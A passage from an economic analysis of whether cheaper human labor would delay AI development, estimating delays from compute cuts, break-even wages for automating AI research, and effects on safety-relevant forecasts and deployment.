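If AI competes only for professional and office work, the 20 percent fall in rich-country pay would cut spending by about 21 percent instead of 9 percent and cause a delay of about three months.

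The last column uses an estimate of algorithmic progress from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). If algorithms improve regardless of how much compute researchers have, effective compute grows almost ninefold a year and makes up for a cut sooner. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a cut would probably slow algorithmic progress too, and the middle column is closer to the theory in that paper.

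The estimate also assumes that chip prices stay the same. If factories are selling everything they can make, lower demand might make chips cheaper, which would shorten the delay. The estimate assumes that companies cut research, training and customer service by the same proportion, although they could protect training. Finally, it assumes that each level of ability requires a certain amount of effective compute. The 2025 paper offers some support for this, because within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

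A lasting fall in the growth rate of compute delays progress much more than a one-time cut in compute, and the delay is longer for more distant goals. If a capability needs 100 times today's compute, developers whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year reach it in 5.0 years. A one-time 20 percent cut in compute extends this to 5.3 years, while slowing growth to twofold a year extends it to 6.6 years. If the capability needs only ten times today's compute, the same slowdown in growth delays it by about ten months.

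Cheap labor would have to keep reducing expected revenue year after year to have that kind of effect. If pay everywhere rose one percentage point a year more slowly and developers cut their budgets to match, they would reach the goal at 100 times today's compute about four weeks later. Physical limits on growth are a more serious concern. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds a year between deciding to build and having the chips running. The next tenfold increase would then take 3.5 years rather than 2.5, and a 20 percent budget cut would cause a delay of about four months.

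A recent proposal to slow AI down deliberately gives a rough check on this arithmetic. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that companies limit research on making AI more capable to 15 percent of their compute. They estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast improvement driven by AI itself, by about a year. In their example, a company starts at 64 percent, so the cap cuts the compute for that research by about three-quarters. The simple formula gives a delay of 19 months, which is of the same order but may be too long.

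Cutting only one part of the work slows progress much less. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, under the AI Futures Project's model, this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly larger.

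### Replacing AI researchers

AI companies employ some of the best-paid people in the world, so low pay in other occupations hardly weakens their reason to automate their own research.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 230 working days, that is about $550,000 a year, roughly what a well-paid researcher costs. Running the models presumably costs OpenAI less than the list price.

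A three-hour task shows how little these decisions depend on the exact salary. Suppose a researcher costs $250 an hour, an attempt by an agent costs $50, and checking the result takes half an hour. (The last two numbers are invented.) The expected saving is

*p* × 3 × *w* − 0.5 × *w* − $50

where *p* is the agent's success rate and *w* the researcher's hourly cost. At October's 46 percent the agent saves $170 a task, while at March's 23 percent it loses about $2. The break-even wage fell from $263 an hour to $57 in seven months, because the agents got better.

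Success rates varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to customers. By the same arithmetic, the break-even wage is about $27 an hour for monitoring and $200 for writing that code. DeepSeek's advertised top salary of about $210,000, or $105 an hour, is well below American pay but above the overall break-even wage of $57. OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give to agents, so the success rate might be lower for the rest of their work.

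Saving salaries is only part of the benefit of automation. If a company spends $10 billion a year developing models and automation lets it finish the same work a month sooner, that month is worth about $830 million, or what 1,700 researchers cost in a year.

Lower pay for researchers, like lower pay for data annotators, would make AI cheaper to build and probably speed up its development. If researchers' pay fell by 20 percent, the same budget could hire 25 percent more of them. In a Cobb-Douglas formula in which labor has a weight of 0.4 (close to its share of costs at the leading companies), research would go about 9 percent faster.

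How much automation would speed up research depends on whether people or compute limit it now. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) uses a Cobb-Douglas formula. If AI does a fraction *f* of the research work, the human staff counts as 1/(1 − *f*) times as large, so automating 90 percent of the work makes each researcher count as ten. The AI Futures Project treats researchers and compute as slightly harder to substitute for each other than METR does. Others think experiments need so much compute that extra researchers add little. The table shows the speedup if compute stays the same and labor and compute have equal weights.

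| How easily labor replaces compute (elasticity) | 90% automated | 99% automated | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas, as in METR's model) | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.87 (the AI Futures Project's central value) | 2.9 times | 6.7 times | 87 times |
| 0.33 (compute is a strict limit) | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |

Automating 90 percent of research leads to similar progress in the first two cases, so evidence from partly automated research won't easily tell them apart. The AI Futures Project's 90 percent range for the effect of unlimited coding labor is 2 to 201 times. Its model also leaves out some factors, such as limits on working in parallel. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, researchers argue that these limits could hold up progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

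The dispute over whether compute or labor limits AI progress matters a great deal for safety but only slightly for the effect of wages. Cheaper researchers add little to progress if compute is the limit, and if labor is the limit they help, but far less than automation does.

### Whether AI undercuts itself by making labor cheap

AI could also change wages, as San notes in the paper on harvesting patents. If plentiful labor discourages labor-saving inventions, an advance in AI that frees workers or lowers wages would discourage the next one, and fewer people would lose their jobs to AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo's balance between old and new tasks works similarly. San's evidence concerns harvest workers leaving American farms, so it supports this argument about AI only by analogy.

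Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a different conclusion about the long run. He assumes that developers eventually work out how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that compute grows without limit. He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or advancing science, and "supplementary" if it can, as perhaps with live entertainment. AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too.

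Human pay then depends on the compute that a worker saves. If it takes $30 of compute to do an hour of an accountant's work, no employer will pay the accountant more than $30. Competition keeps the pay from falling far below $30, because any employer who hires the accountant frees compute worth that much. In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, output is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + the sum over workers of the compute each one replaces)

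where *Q* is total compute and *A* is what one unit of it adds to output. Compute earns *A* per unit however much of it there is, and workers share a fixed sum while output grows. Their share of income therefore falls toward zero.

Restrepo's long run weakens San's feedback, in which cheap labor removes the reason to build more AI. In Restrepo's long run, cheap labor and cheap AI are the same thing, and an extra data center still earns *A* per unit of compute. Investors care whether *A* is higher than the cost of building and running the data center. Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AI, provided that labor and compute are the only scarce resources. If he is right, AI would not make labor cheap on average, although some workers would lose a lot.

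The long run may also be years away. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, so eight billion brains perform at least 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The world's AI chips could perform about 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second in 2025, according to an estimate cited in a response to Restrepo's chapter. With that capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips would match all human brains in 10 to 15 years, if AI used compute as efficiently as a brain does.

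Wages can affect when work is automated, but only if compute is scarce. Restrepo describes two extreme paths. If algorithms are the limit, AI takes over each kind of work as soon as developers work out how, whatever people earn, and wages in that work can drop suddenly. If compute is the limit, it goes first to the work where it saves the most, and cheaper workers stay in place until compute is more plentiful.

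Restrepo's chapter can't show whether cheap labor slows investment in compute, because he assumes the growth of compute instead of explaining it. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this their main criticism of the path to advanced AI. They argue that if chips and algorithms stop getting cheaper, AI could remain more expensive than people for many tasks for a long time. Investors would then have no reason to add more compute, and its growth would stop. San's feedback is strongest in that case. Suppose the compute for an hour of work costs $20 and AI has already driven the wage from $50 down to $20. More compute would push the wage below $20, so building it would lose money. If the cost of compute falls to $5, building more becomes profitable again. Labor that AI has made cheap can hold AI back only if the cost of compute falls more slowly than wages.

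Two pieces of evidence that Thompson and colleagues offered in October 2025 now look weaker. They noted that the best AI scored 16 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while the average person scored 62 percent. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026. They also cited Svanberg and colleagues' finding that people would stay cheaper for many visual tasks for decades even if automation costs halved every year, but that estimate applies to systems each firm builds for itself. Their evidence about chips remains stronger. Annual improvement in microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. AI chips kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits.

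Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, objects that physical work is much harder to automate than office work. If no amount of compute can do some essential physical task, workers keep a fixed share of income however much compute there is. If the task merely needs a very large amount of compute, they keep that share only for a time. In Bara's example, AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92 if compute grows by 22 percent a year, or after 2.5 and 20 years if it grows 2.5-fold a year. These dates are only illustrative, because the example sets the whole world's compute against the work of half a million people, and compute is not expected to grow 2.5-fold a year for two decades. But the automation of cognitive work before physical work supports the idea that displaced office workers may look for physical work, lowering pay there and delaying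 robots more than language models.

Falling pay could also slow AI by reducing workers' savings. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026), those savings fund part of automation, and they shrink as AI replaces workers. Automation stops depending on them once the owners of machines and AI save enough to fund it themselves. Suppose continued automation needs $12 of investment out of every $100 of income, and owners save a quarter of what they receive. If owners receive $40, they provide $10 and workers have to provide the other $2. Once owners receive $60, they provide $15 and no longer need workers' savings. The companies now building data centers already finance much of the construction from their own profits, so a fall in workers' savings probably has little effect on investment in frontier AI.

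### Effects on the forecasts that matter for safety

The table gives the likely effect of cheaper labor on five things that forecasters and policymakers want to know. The sizes of these effects are rough estimates from the calculations above.

| Forecast | Effect of cheaper labor | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Date of highly capable AI | Later | Days or weeks if pay falls in poor countries, up to about three months if professional pay in rich countries falls by 20% |
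| Speed of automated research | Almost none, or slightly faster if researchers themselves are cheaper | Under 10% |
| Breadth of deployment | Narrower for a time in low-wage places | Up to a few years for AI that is expensive to run |
| Order of capabilities | Less effort on whichever work has become cheap | Modest, because ease of checking also matters |
| Time for institutions to adapt | More time to adjust to AI in local workplaces, little more before dangerous capabilities arrive | Years for some workplaces, weeks for dangerous capabilities |

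A three-month delay due to labor costs is far smaller than the uncertainty in the forecasts. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gave a range from 2027 (10th percentile) to 2085 (90th percentile). Labor costs would matter more if the AI companies were so close to a financing limit that slightly lower expected revenue led investors to withdraw altogether.

Cheap labor has its largest effect on deployment. If the cost of AI for a task halves every year, AI becomes cheaper than a low-paid worker about 3.3 years after it becomes cheaper than a worker paid ten times as much. The delay is much shorter where AI already costs less than low-paid workers, as it does for many tasks whose results are quick to check. Part of the delay in poor countries comes from missing digital records and poor internet connections, which higher wages wouldn't fix.

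High pay gives companies a reason to automate programming and AI research before care work or cleaning. AI could therefore speed up its own development while most jobs still require human manual labor, so rising unemployment would be a late warning. Cheap manual labor widens the gap between automating AI research and automating manual work by reducing demand for robots. GATE can't represent this gap because it ranks all tasks on a single scale of difficulty.

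In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that society may need the option to gain time to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight. Cheap labor is a poor way to gain that time. Halving pay across all the world's poorer countries would delay AI by less than three weeks, by the estimate above, and would cause enormous suffering. Lifland estimates that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each stronger model for research on the next would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months.

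Slow local adoption does not always give a poor country time to adjust. A Philippine call center may keep its human agents because their wages are low, but its American clients can switch to AI as soon as it is cheap enough, and the jobs would disappear before most Philippine firms had used AI.
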